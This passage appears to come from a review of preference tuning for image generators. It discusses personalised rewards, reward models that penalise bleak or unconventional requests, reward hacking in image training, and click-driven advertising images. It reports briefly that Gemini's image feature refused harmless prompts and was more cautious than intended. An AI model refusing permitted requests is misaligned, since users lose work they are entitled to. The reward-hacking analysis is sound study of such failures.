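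The choice of loss can make this better or worse. In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues drew preferred points from two clusters, which held 60 and 40 per cent of the points. Diffusion-DPO spread its output widely, while their method concentrated on the larger cluster. They consider this an advantage because they think trying to cover every preference produces blurry, diluted pictures. But if the clusters represented two groups of users, 40 per cent of users would no longer get the pictures they prefer.

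Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, give each user a separate reward. They start from about 512 visual attributes, such as art style, palette and mood, and compress them into 50 dimensions. A network scores every picture on all 50, and the reward for user $u$ is a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,c)=\lambda_u^\top s(x,c)$$

where $s$ is the list of 50 scores and $\lambda_u$ is the user's own list of weights. The program finds the weights by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to that user's past choices.

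An example with two dimensions, vividness and simplicity, shows why separate weights for each user help. Picture A scores 2 for vividness and 0 for simplicity, and picture B scores 0 and 1. A user with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0.5, so the model predicts an 82 per cent chance that this user chooses A. For a user with weights of −0.5 and 1, the chance is 12 per cent. If the model used the average of their weights, it would predict 44 per cent for both users, which is a poor prediction for either.

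Some users have made few choices, so the full method splits each list of weights into a shared part and a personal part, which training keeps small. A new user's weights therefore start close to the average taste and move away from it as the user makes more choices.

Bai and colleagues tested this on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, holding back 50 choices from each. Personal weights predicted about 77 per cent of the held-back choices correctly, compared with just under 70 per cent for shared weights. The gain ranged from 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on how many past choices were available. This shows that a good part of what looks like noise in the pooled data is consistent disagreement between people. These figures aren't comparable with PickScore's 70.5 per cent, which comes from a different set of choices. Every user in the test had also made more than 60 choices, and casual users may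 be harder to predict.

To make pictures for a particular user, the program leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise in 30 small steps to raise that user's reward. GPT-5.5, shown ten of the user's past choices, chose the personalised picture over the ordinary one in 63.0 per cent of comparisons. A much simpler method, adding a written summary of the user's tastes to the prompt, reached 55.7 per cent.

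The general scores hardly changed. The personalised picture scored higher on PickScore in 47.6 per cent of comparisons, and on three other general measures in between 45.4 and 52.0 per cent. Since the pictures still suited one person better, this is unusually clear evidence of alignment without general improvement.

The weak point is that a language model judged the new pictures, which the users themselves never saw. A language model may weigh a picture's qualities differently from a person. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026) found that judgements of qualities such as beauty, anatomy and style were much less closely related to one another in language models than in people. Anatomical accuracy was especially hard for the models to learn to judge.

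Even a perfect record of someone's taste would leave out what a particular picture is for. Bansal and colleagues note that preferences vary with context as well as between people, but Bai and colleagues' weights stay the same whatever the user is making. The shop owner may have a long history of choosing dark, crowded paintings but would still need a bright picture with an empty corner for the product page.

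## Requests for images that are not conventionally beautiful

A designer working on a book about loneliness might ask for a dim street with faded colours and a bus that readers can barely make out. If people who knew nothing about the book compared that picture with a bright, sharp one, they would probably pick the bright one. A generator tuned on such choices may then draw a bright street even when the prompt describes a dim one.

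Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested ten generators on requests like this. They prepared the pictures in four steps:

1. They took 300 captions of ordinary photographs from COCO, a standard collection.
2. For each caption they drew two to four visual qualities at random from a list of twelve, including lighting, colour, detail and emotion. A published guide for annotators describes what a bad result looks like for each quality.
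3. A language model rewrote the caption to ask for those bad results. One rewritten prompt describes the dim street and the barely visible bus.
4. Each generator drew one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt.

HPSv3, one of the learned predictors of human preference from the previous section, then scored both pictures against the original caption. Scored this way, a picture that follows the rewritten prompt should do badly, because it is meant to be blurred, gloomy or ugly. These are some of the average scores:

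| Generator | Ordinary prompt | Unconventional prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux (Flux Dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, tuned on object composition | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux's attempts at bad pictures score higher than Flux Dev's and Nano Banana's attempts at good ones.

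A picture can score low without matching its prompt, so a language model also judged which picture in each pair fitted the rewritten prompt better. Its judgements agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). In about 64 per cent of DanceFlux's pairs, requesting an unconventional picture made the second picture no better a match than the first.

The effect depends on the tuning. DanceFlux and Playground, a version of SDXL tuned for looks, succeeded significantly less often than the models they came from. Stable Diffusion tuned on PickScore produced more polished pictures throughout, but they still moved in the requested direction about as often as before tuning.

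### Reward models that mark down the right picture

Guo and colleagues gave the reward models a similar choice. Each one scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt, and a choice counted as correct if it matched the language model's:

| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP match pictures to text and have no training on human preferences. Several of the other scorers are tuned versions of them, so the rewritten prompts can't have been too complicated for networks of this kind. For the lonely bus, HPSv3 scored the ordinary picture 14.56 and the one that matched the prompt 11.89.

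The highest scores in the table may overstate the scorers' ability. The published F1 scores imply that the unconventional picture was the right answer in nearly every pair, so a scorer that always favored the less polished picture would also have done well. This does not explain HPSv3's result, which was worse than random guessing.

The same bias is easier to isolate with emotion, because a face's expression can be changed while the rest of the picture stays the same. Guo and colleagues reported a test with edited faces in a 2026 conference poster. In one example, HPSv3 scored a happy face 14.60, and the same face 12.80 when sad, 11.40 when angry and 10.60 when afraid. When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 chose the angry picture only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for BLIP.

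Famous paintings also score badly. HPSv3 gives typical polished AI pictures about 10 to 15, but it gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, more than two standard deviations below Nano Banana's average for ordinary prompts. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* gets 1.73. Some reward models scored a set of about 10,000 real artworks lower than the output of very early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

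The paintings are weaker evidence than the prompts. HPSv3 was trained mostly on photographs and AI pictures, with few paintings. A flower study by Renoir, which few people would call ugly, also scores below average, at 8.44. The low scores may therefore reflect brushwork as much as bleak subject matter. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause hardly matters, since people ask generators for painted styles and a generator tuned on HPSv3 would learn to avoid them. That's right about training, but the score for *The Scream* still can't show whether HPSv3 penalizes despair.

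### Is a default taste good enough?

Guo and colleagues object to a single standard of beauty for reasons beyond accuracy. They say that a reward model represents an imaginary person rather than any actual user, because it averages the choices of many people. They also argue that developers who keep bleak pictures out are often protecting their own reputations, and that satire and protest have long relied on ugliness. In their poster, they predict that users will learn to ask for what the model does well, polished pictures will fill public feeds, and the next round of preference data will reflect what people have got used to. They present this feedback loop as a risk and don't measure it.

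The best argument for a default taste is that it serves most users. Someone who types "a bus on a street" almost certainly wants to see the bus. Many of the qualities in the experiment, such as noise, smudges and broken objects, are defects in nearly every other context. A company that has to pick one default should pick the one that pleases the most people.

Guo and colleagues agree that a system may reasonably follow general taste when the prompt doesn't specify otherwise, but they insist that it follow the user's request when the user asks for something else. They compare a generator that can't do this to a photo editor that won't blur images. They also say that only one of their twelve qualities, clarity, involves what could count as a technical flaw.

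The reply therefore justifies a polished picture when the prompt doesn't mention style, but it is weak for the lonely bus. It would be stronger if following odd requests made a model's ordinary pictures worse. Nano Banana is evidence against such a trade-off, since its ordinary pictures score about the same as Flux Dev's and it follows the unconventional prompts much more closely. But it is a closed commercial system, so we can't tell how its makers achieved both, or whether a small open model could do the same.

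*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* is more pessimistic. It compares aesthetic rewards to the nineteenth-century Paris Salon, which rejected new art. It also argues that styles arise as responses to particular materials and circumstances, so a generator that learns only from finished pictures picks up only the surface of a style. If this is right, removing the aesthetic reward would let the designer get the dim street, but it wouldn't enable the generator to originate a movement like Impressionism.

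### Gemini's pictures of people

Google had a similar problem with a default unrelated to beauty. In February 2024 it added a feature to its Gemini app for generating pictures of people, and suspended it three weeks later. According to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024), the pictures that caused outrage included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the app appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people.

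Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may not want to see people of only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those that name a particular kind of person or a historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts.

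As with the bus, the default was sensible when a prompt left something unspecified, but wrong when the prompt had specified it. Raghavan mentions only "tuning" in the post, not a reward, so there is no basis for calling this case reward hacking.

### How optimisation exploits what a score leaves out

Reward hacking starts from a difference between the score and the goal. A learned preference score combines the match to the prompt, the lighting, the colours and much else into one number, with weights that reflect what people usually choose. If the designer's purpose needs different weights, the score doesn't fully measure that purpose.

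The reward-tilted distribution from earlier shows how quickly this matters. HPSv3 preferred the wrong bus picture by 2.67 points. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the base model draws the dim street for 80 per cent of its attempts and the bright one for the rest. Tuning on HPSv3 with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ changes the odds of getting the dim street to

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{2.67}{\beta}\right)$$

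which gives:

| $\beta$ | Attempts that show the dim street |
|---|---|
| no reward | 80% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2% |

The base model could already make the picture the designer wanted. Training it on the reward makes it produce that picture less often, and the effect grows with stronger training.

Whether this counts as hacking depends on whose goal counts. Guo and colleagues say it isn't a technical failure, because the models are doing what their makers trained them to do. If the goal was to please the average voter, DanceFlux may well have succeeded. Other results are harder to defend whichever goal is used, because hardly anyone would want them.

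In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a generator that doesn't use diffusion, on several rewards, including HPS, an object detector, HPS and the detector together, and a language model tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. With HPS alone, the pictures became garish and objects were misplaced, and after about 1,200 training steps the scores began to collapse. The detector and the language model led to plain scenes with one object in the middle, which are easy to check but less varied.

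All four settings also produced broken objects, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. The rewards did not reliably detect these faults. In 202 pairs where only one picture had such a fault, HPS scored the picture without the fault higher 53 per cent of the time. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the pairs.

Hong and colleagues then built an extra reward for this omission. They asked a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic faults, and used about 200 example pictures to improve the wording of the question automatically. The resulting ArtifactReward chose correctly in 80 per cent of the pairs. Here is what it did for the larger Janus-Pro model on a benchmark where GPT-4o rates the pictures:

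| Reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Tuning on HPS alone made the pictures prettier, less realistic and slightly less faithful, which is consistent with reward hacking. But the smaller Janus-Pro model improved on all three measures with every reward. A weak generator can pick up new faults from a flawed reward and still end up better overall.

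ArtifactReward mostly addresses general defects. It could easily have become another obstacle for the designer, since a deliberately blurred street might look like a fault. One version of the improved question tells the judge to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements, but it also lists irregular lighting as a possible fault.

### People nobody asked for

Long training can also add things to a picture. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from a diffusion model and used it to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. After 780 steps, the generator sometimes put people into scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, because the reward model tended to score pictures with people higher. The generator also drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't specify a photograph, much as the animals in Black and colleagues' experiment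 had turned into cartoons.

*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports the first of these tendencies with HPSv3. The prompt asked only for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 steps of tuning, the picture also showed a person, and HPSv3 still gave it a high score.

The two reward models probably both favor faces because they share training data. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained theirs on the comparisons published with HPSv3. If people comparing pictures tend to prefer the one with a face, any reward model trained on their choices may learn to score faces highly, whatever the prompt.

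### Where biases in brightness and colour come from

In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) traced some biases to the data. They worked on inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. The model made 16 candidates for each gap, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the pair served as training data for direct preference optimisation. They repeated this with nine reward models and two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

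GPT-4 then rated the results for brightness, for complexity of composition and for vividness of colour. For BrushNet the ratings were:

| Reward model | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |

HPSv2 pulls the model towards bright, busy and vivid pictures, and PickScore towards dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. The differences for FLUX.1 Fill were in the same direction, but the largest was little more than one point.

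To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from the training data of each reward model and had GPT-4 rate the winners and losers. In HPSv2's data, the winners scored higher by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In PickScore's data, which came from the Pick-a-Pic users, no difference exceeded 0.25. These results explain HPSv2's scoring well but PickScore's less well, because data with almost no preference for brightness should produce a neutral scorer rather than one that favours dark images. PickScore may only seem to favour them when compared with HPSv2. If PickScore is fairly neutral, that would also fit the results above, where it was the most reliable of the listed preference models on unconventional prompts.

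The same bias can help one generator and harm another. Tuning on HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vivid pictures unnaturally vivid, but it improved FLUX.1 Fill's, which are plain. As Yuan and colleagues tuned BrushNet on more data chosen by HPSv2, the automatic preference scores kept rising, but GPT-4's overall ratings fell in the later stages.

### Do the remedies work?

A KL penalty is the most common safeguard against reward hacking. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, it kept image quality close to the original without reducing accuracy. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that KL penalties, limits on the size of each update and continued training on ordinary pictures all delay reward hacking, but they don't claim that any of these prevents it. In the lonely bus example, a larger penalty weight $\beta$ weakens the pull towards the bright street but doesn't remove it.

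Early stopping has a similar limit. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that stopping before a collapse does not fix its cause. Early stopping also requires some sign that the damage has begun. Liu, Yang and colleagues kept PickScore out of training and used it as a check. It first rose with the training reward and later stalled or fell, which would have been a reasonable time to stop. But a second score can only reveal faults that affect it. The designer's problem may start long before that score stalls, since DanceFlux makes excellent ordinary pictures and shows no sign of collapse.

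Combining several reward models works if their errors differ. Yuan and colleagues' simplest ensemble ranks the candidates under each of the nine reward models and averages the ranks. Their calibrated version gives candidate $x_i$ the reward

$$R(x_i)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\mathbf{1}\{r_j(x_i)>r_j(x_k)\}$$

where $L$ is the number of reward models, $N$ is the number of candidates, and the last term is 1 if reward model $j$ prefers $x_i$ to $x_k$ and 0 otherwise. A picture that beats 12 of its 15 rivals under one reward model and 6 of 15 under another gets $(0.8+0.4)/2=0.6$. A reward model that hands out extreme scores therefore has no more influence than a cautious one.

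Training changes too. Ordinary direct preference optimisation always gains something by widening the gap between the better and the worse picture. The calibrated version aims for a gap proportional to the difference in $R$, and it penalises the model for going past that. These are GPT-4's overall ratings out of 100:

| Reward for choosing pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 79.4 | 83.9 |
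| Average rank over nine reward models | 83.1 | 87.6 |
| Average rank without the weakest one | 83.7 | 89.0 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 83.7 | 88.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the simple average. In a blind comparison, 30 volunteers also preferred the models tuned with it to the untuned ones. Calibration adds little. Dropping one poor reward model did at least as well, and for BrushNet the extra 0.6 points are smaller than the variation between repeated ratings.

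Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the reward models share. Yuan and colleagues noticed that their calibrated ensemble amplified such biases, so they offset them by giving more weight to CLIP and another network without preference training. That would probably help the designer too, because CLIP and BLIP did well on the unconventional prompts.

Rubrics tackle the omission more directly. A rubric is a written checklist, like the ones for skin diseases, which a vision-language model applies to each picture. In Kao and colleagues' method the reward is

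$$s(x,c)=\sum_{j} w_j\,s_j(x,c)$$

where $s_j$ is the probability that the judge answers "yes" to criterion $j$ for picture $x$ and prompt $c$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. The judge proposes criteria by explaining why people preferred one picture to another. A regression then finds the weights that best predict the choices and discards criteria that add nothing. The program next looks at the pairs it still gets wrong and proposes new criteria for them. All this takes only 256 pairs of pictures. A generator tuned on the resulting rubric drew the hat and the snowball without adding a person, and Kao and colleagues report better results on two tests of prompt following than with single-number reward models.

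Their rubric is the same for every prompt, however, and it comes from ordinary human preferences. If people usually choose brighter pictures, it could include "the scene is well lit". Kao and colleagues describe another method, RubricRL, that writes a new checklist for each prompt during training. For the book cover, the checklist could include a dim street and a bus that is hard to see, so the reward would favour the right picture. The method would still depend on a judge that can apply unusual criteria fairly. Kao and colleagues found that vision-language models without learned criteria can be up to 10 per cent worse than trained reward models at predicting people's choices, but this designer does not need a prediction of typical choices.

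### Krea's deliberate narrowing

The company Krea instead tuned a model to its own taste. It wanted to avoid the "AI look", which Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes as waxy skin, overly smooth textures and generic compositions. Black Forest Labs, which developed the model with Krea, calls it "opinionated" in its announcement, *FLUX.1 Krea*, and says that it overcomes the oversaturated look.

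Krea's team blamed popular aesthetic reward models for part of the problem. Guo and colleagues recount that the team found systematic biases in these models and argued that averaging people's tastes gives a compromise that satisfies nobody. The team therefore started from a raw version of Flux, without the usual tuning for looks, and tuned it towards pictures its own members liked. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) compared one of the new model's pictures with one from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the same prompt, a caped figure by an office lift. The compositions were almost identical, but OpenAI's picture was "shiny" and Krea's looked like a street snapshot.

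Although Krea was tuned to a specific taste, it followed unconventional prompts better than any other version of Flux in Guo and colleagues' experiment, and its HPSv3 score fell from 12.1 to 7.7. They suggest that this is because the raw model had kept more of its range, because Krea's tuning was light, or because it was tuned to a taste other than the general one, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. Users who like Krea's style can choose it knowingly, and others can use a different model, but someone who types a prompt into a general-purpose app usually doesn't know whose taste it follows.

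## Advertisements and comics

An advertiser can test a picture by publishing it. Online shops measure each advertising image's click-through rate, which is the share of its appearances on customers' screens that lead to a click. Researchers at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, have published several methods for improving advertisements, most of which use clicks as feedback.

Their early systems don't redraw the product. The seller supplies a photograph with the background cut away, and a version of Stable Diffusion draws a new background from a written description. At every denoising step the program puts the original product back:

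$$x_t\leftarrow(1-M)\,x_t+M\,x_{\text{product}}$$

where $M$ is 1 inside the product's outline and 0 outside it.

### Accurate products in misleading pictures

The picture around a product can mislead viewers even when the product is unchanged. *Towards Reliable Advertising Image Generation Using Human Feedback* (Du, Feng et al., 2024) describes four common faults. The product may float in the air or be the wrong size, like a massage chair smaller than the cabinet beside it. A busy background may hide the product, or the generator may add legs or a pedestal that seem to be part of the product.

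Annotators with advertising experience labelled 1,058,230 generated images as usable or as showing one of these faults. Du and colleagues trained a network to predict the labels from the generated image, the original product photograph, the product's title, and automatically computed maps of depth and of what stands out. The program can then keep generating images until the network predicts that one is usable.

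To reduce the number of attempts needed, they also tuned the generator by backpropagation, using the network's predicted probability of "usable" as the reward. Without a safeguard, the share of pictures that passed rose to 99.8 per cent, but the backgrounds became repetitive and ugly. This was reward hacking, since a plain background avoids all four faults.

A KL penalty worked poorly because it also held the generator close to its old mistakes. As the penalty grew, the share of usable pictures fell. Du and colleagues instead preserved the effect of the prompt. With $c$ for the prompt and $o$ for the product's outline, their extra loss is, apart from a factor that depends on the noise level,

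$$\Big\|\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,o)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,o)\big]-\big[\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,c,o)-\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,o)\big]\Big\|$$

Each bracket is the difference the prompt makes to the noise estimate, which classifier-free guidance amplifies. The generator may change how it places a kettle in a snowy landscape, but the words "snowy mountain" must affect the picture as much as before. If the generator produced the same blank background for every prompt, the first bracket would shrink towards zero and the loss would rise.

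These are the shares of usable pictures for 1,000 products, with one attempt each:

| Method | Usable, by the network | Usable, by human inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Faults listed in the negative prompt | 62.9% | 73.2% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 57.3% | 71.8% |
| Backpropagation, no safeguard | 84.7% | 84.9% |
| Backpropagation, prompt effect preserved | 85.5% | 86.3% |

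The network's figures exaggerate the gain. The share of usable pictures rose by 29 points on the network's count but only 16 on the human one, because the network had rejected many of the original generator's pictures that people accepted. Fifty advertising practitioners also ranked usable pictures by preference, and they placed the last method's pictures about as high as the original generator's and well above those from backpropagation without the safeguard.

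Du and colleagues also tried ImageReward, the predictor of human preference, as the only reward. The pictures became more attractive, but the share that the network classed as usable fell from 56.4 to 31.5 per cent, because the backgrounds became so detailed that they obscured the products. In this case, tuning one generator on general preferences made it worse at a particular job, a possibility the classifier studies had left open.

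FID was little help because every method's pictures contain the same products. It was 16.26 for the final method and 18.52 for one whose backgrounds had collapsed. *Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with general image-comparison networks, which gave two advertisements for the same product nearly the same similarity score whether or not they shared a background.

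In a one-week live test with over 60 million appearances, generated images raised the click-through rate by 2.2 per cent. But these images came from the dataset Du and colleagues made before tuning the generator, so the test doesn't show that the tuned generator's images attract more clicks.

### Learning which picture gets more clicks

A usable, attractive picture may still draw few clicks, so Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) made clicks the goal in *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*. They used a month of records for 3.4 million images of a million products. Some products attract far more clicks than others whatever the picture, so the researchers compared only images of the same product. They trained a vision-language model to predict which of two images, shown side by side, had the higher click-through rate, and also gave it details such as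 the product's title and category.

It was right 58.6 per cent of the time. General-purpose models from the same period, including GPT-4o, were right close to 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

Part of the difficulty must lie in the data. An image needed only 50 appearances to enter the training set. *One Size, Many Fits* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a click rate of 1.46 per cent for an untuned system. At that rate, 50 appearances would bring 0.73 clicks on average, so one accidental click could decide which image "won". The test images had at least 1,000 appearances, or about 15 clicks at the same rate, and chance could easily change that number by four.

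Chen and colleagues then used the reward model to tune a second language model, which writes the background descriptions. This model writes two descriptions for each product, the image generator draws a picture from each, and the reward model picks the better picture. The two descriptions then form a training pair for direct preference optimisation. Chen and colleagues left the image generator unchanged because they found that tuning it affected the pictures much less than changing the description did.

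A serious side effect of this tuning was that fewer backgrounds suited their products. Advertising professionals judged 84.2 per cent of backgrounds suitable before the tuning, but only 59.7 per cent after five rounds. If sports scenes attract clicks for running shoes, the model may start to put cosmetics in sports scenes too.

Their remedy adds a second comparison. Let $P$ be the product's picture and details, $y^+$ the winning description, and

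$$s(y|P)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|P)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|P)}$$

which measures how much tuning has raised the probability of a description for that product. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before it. The extra loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(s(y^+|P)-s(y^+|\hat P)\big)$$

where $\hat P$ is a spoiled version of the product information, with 75 per cent of the picture hidden or with text from another product. The description stays the same on both sides, so the model can lower this loss only by paying attention to the product. A sports scene has to become more likely for the shoes than for the mismatched product. With this loss, 79.8 per cent of backgrounds still suited their products after five rounds.

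Chen and colleagues tested the system live for a week in 44 product categories, with over 10 million appearances. The click-through rate was 7.4 per cent higher than with the untuned description writer, compared with 5.7 per cent higher for ordinary preference optimisation. These gains are relative, so a 7.4 per cent gain on a rate of 1.46 per cent would give 1.57 per cent. For digital products, the new method, with its extra loss, gained 3.2 per cent, less than the 5.8 per cent from ordinary preference optimisation. In a separate test with over 60 million appearances, adding the new images to the site raised the click-through rate by 2 per cent.

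### Different customers and real clicks

A reward based on everyone's clicks has the same weakness as a reward based on everyone's taste, and Chen and colleagues list it as a limitation. Lu and colleagues found that preferences for smartphone pictures differed mainly between men and women, while for shoes they differed more by age. Their system sorts the people who have viewed a product into at most five groups and makes a picture for each. These are the live results for 10,000 products:

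| System | Click-through rate | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.46% | n/a |
| Chen and colleagues' system | 1.51% | +3.4% |
| New system without group information | 1.48% | +1.4% |
| New system | 1.54% | +5.5% |

The new system gets three more clicks per 10,000 appearances than the older one. Xu and colleagues go further and try to tailor an advertisement to each customer, based on the images and texts the customer has clicked on before.

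Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, dropped the learned reward model because its accuracy was so low. Their system edits existing advertisements instead of drawing new backgrounds. They had a vision-language model describe 550,000 advertisements by 51 attributes, such as layout and text position, and chose 28 attributes that were related to clicks. They then trained a smaller model to suggest edits, which another program carried out. They published the edited pictures and built 68,704 preference pairs from the real clicks.

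Because the order of independent edits doesn't affect the final picture, they added a penalty for giving the same list of edits different probabilities in a different order. In this table, four automatic judges ranked the pictures for looks, and a lower average rank is better:

| Who suggested the edits | Change in click-through rate | Average rank for looks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original advertisements) | n/a | 3.48 |
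| Model tuned on clicks, ordinary method | +0.68% | 3.03 |
| The same, with shuffled suggestions added | +1.29% | 2.63 |
| GPT | +3.25% | 3.40 |
| Gemini | +5.52% | 3.27 |
| Model tuned on clicks, with the order penalty | +6.86% | 2.55 |

Rankings by looks and by clicks often differ. The second tuned model's pictures ranked well above Gemini's for looks, but their gain in clicks was less than a quarter of Gemini's. Still, the best system for clicks was also the best for looks, so the two goals don't have to conflict.

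Click feedback contributed less than the last row suggests, because Gemini, a general-purpose model, achieved most of the gain without this tuning. A penalty on word order raised the gain surprisingly far, from 1.29 to 6.86 per cent, and the paper gives no margins of error. Chen and colleagues' system gained only 0.20 per cent in the same test, which measured gains over advertisements already in use. The 7.4 per cent they reported themselves was a gain over an untuned model, so the two results don't contradict each other.

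### Why a click isn't a satisfied customer

A click shows that a picture made somebody act, which is evidence about behaviour that surveys and friendly raters can't provide. It doesn't show whether the person liked the product, misunderstood the picture or touched the screen by accident. The click also happens before the customer has read the description or received the goods.

Suppose the owner of the cup shop tries two pictures, each shown 1,000 times. An honest one gets 15 clicks and three sales. The other has saucers in the background, which some people think come with the cups. It gets 20 clicks and three sales, but two of those buyers return the cups. A reward based on clicks favours the picture with the saucers. The numbers are invented, but Du and colleagues do warn annotators about confusing backgrounds that make it look as if free extras are included.

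The JD.com live tests report click-through rates, not returns, complaints or satisfaction. Purchases would be a better measure. *RELATE* (2026), a system for writing advertising text, includes in its reward the conversion rate, which is usually the share of clicks that lead to a purchase or another desired action. But a customer who bought the cups because of the saucers would still count as a success.

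Something other than clicks therefore has to keep the product accurate. Putting the product's original pixels back into the image prevents the generator from changing details such as a kettle's handle. Du and colleagues' network catches many backgrounds that distort the product's size or shape. Chen and colleagues' extra loss prevents mismatches such as a cosmetics bottle in a stadium, but a background can suit a product and still mislead, for example by showing a saucer with a cup that is sold without one.

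Professionals made a final check of Chen and colleagues' pictures before the live test so that customers saw only suitable backgrounds. This was sensible, but the test therefore can't show whether unsuitable or misleading pictures would have attracted more clicks.

Zhang and colleagues' newer system needs this check even more, because it can change how the product itself appears. Product quantity is one of the 28 attributes it can adjust. Professionals reviewed the edited pictures for visual quality and for how well the product fit the background. A picture with a fourth red cup could meet both criteria, even though the customer would receive only three.

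### Characters that stay the same across panels

Comics need a different kind of accuracy. Character.ai, an app in which people chat with invented characters, also turns those chats into comics. Its blog post *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026) describes a family of models that the company made by training Qwen-Image further. The company wanted readers to recognise the characters in every scene and style.

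The user usually just taps a button. The app writes the prompt from the chat and adds pictures of the characters, so the model has to get everything right in one attempt. Character.ai says that it trained for four needs:

- drawing a character in many styles, including one copied from a reference picture
- putting several characters in one scene, even if one is a cartoon and another photorealistic
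- following instructions about the camera, with 245 positions made from five distances, seven horizontal angles and seven vertical ones
- drawing whole pages of manga and comics

Character.ai calls comics the hardest case. A page needs a sensible panel layout, readable speech bubbles, changing camera angles and clear emotions, and the hero has to look like the same person throughout. The company trained a separate model for manga pages.

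Scoring pictures one at a time can't measure whether a comic's panels work together, just as it can't measure whether a set of pictures will train a classifier well. Six panels might each win a vote for beauty even though the hero's scar moves from one cheek to the other. A reward for similarity between panels would penalize the moved scar, but a generator could raise that reward by repeating the same face and pose six times. In a story, the character has to stay the same while the expression and viewpoint change.

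The post doesn't explain what training method Character.ai used to deal with this. "Post-training" could mean further training on selected comics, tuning on a reward, or both. The post mentions "purpose-built scoring models", but only for automated evaluation. The company compares its pictures side by side with those of other models but gives no scores, win rates or number of tests. The post is therefore good evidence of what the company wanted but only weak evidence that its models deliver it, and it can't be counted as a success for reward tuning.

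### Choosing a model for the next step

Professionals who make commercial pictures can also switch models instead of tuning one. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a blind test that the company Everypixel ran in August and published in September. Thirteen production professionals made 863 comparisons across 48 commercial scenes. The pictures came from OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Qwen Image 2, the fast model FLUX.2 Klein and real photographers.

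GPT Image 2 ranked above the photographs overall, but the direct comparison between the two had no clear winner. The real photographs won 51.7 per cent of the time when the question was which looked more like a plausible photograph. Rebules concludes that no model is best for everything and that the choice depends on what the image will be used for next. A designer might use a fast model for thirty rough ideas, another to edit the chosen one, and a slower, more precise model for the final version.

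This advice is plausible, but the blind test supports only part of it. Several of the recommended models, including Google's Nano Banana 2, weren't in the test, and Everypixel assessed them in separate reviews. Everypixel also sells image services and offers these models through its own site, so it has a commercial interest in customers using several of them.

In a separate test in May, Everypixel's *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark* (2026), four professionals scored 34 pictures on six criteria. GPT Image 2 averaged 9.8 out of 10 for following the prompt, but each picture took 40 to 90 seconds. That is acceptable for a final image but slow for trying out ideas, since twenty variants made one after another would take 13 to 30 minutes. Everypixel recommends Nano Banana 2 for the early stage because it is about a minute faster per picture.

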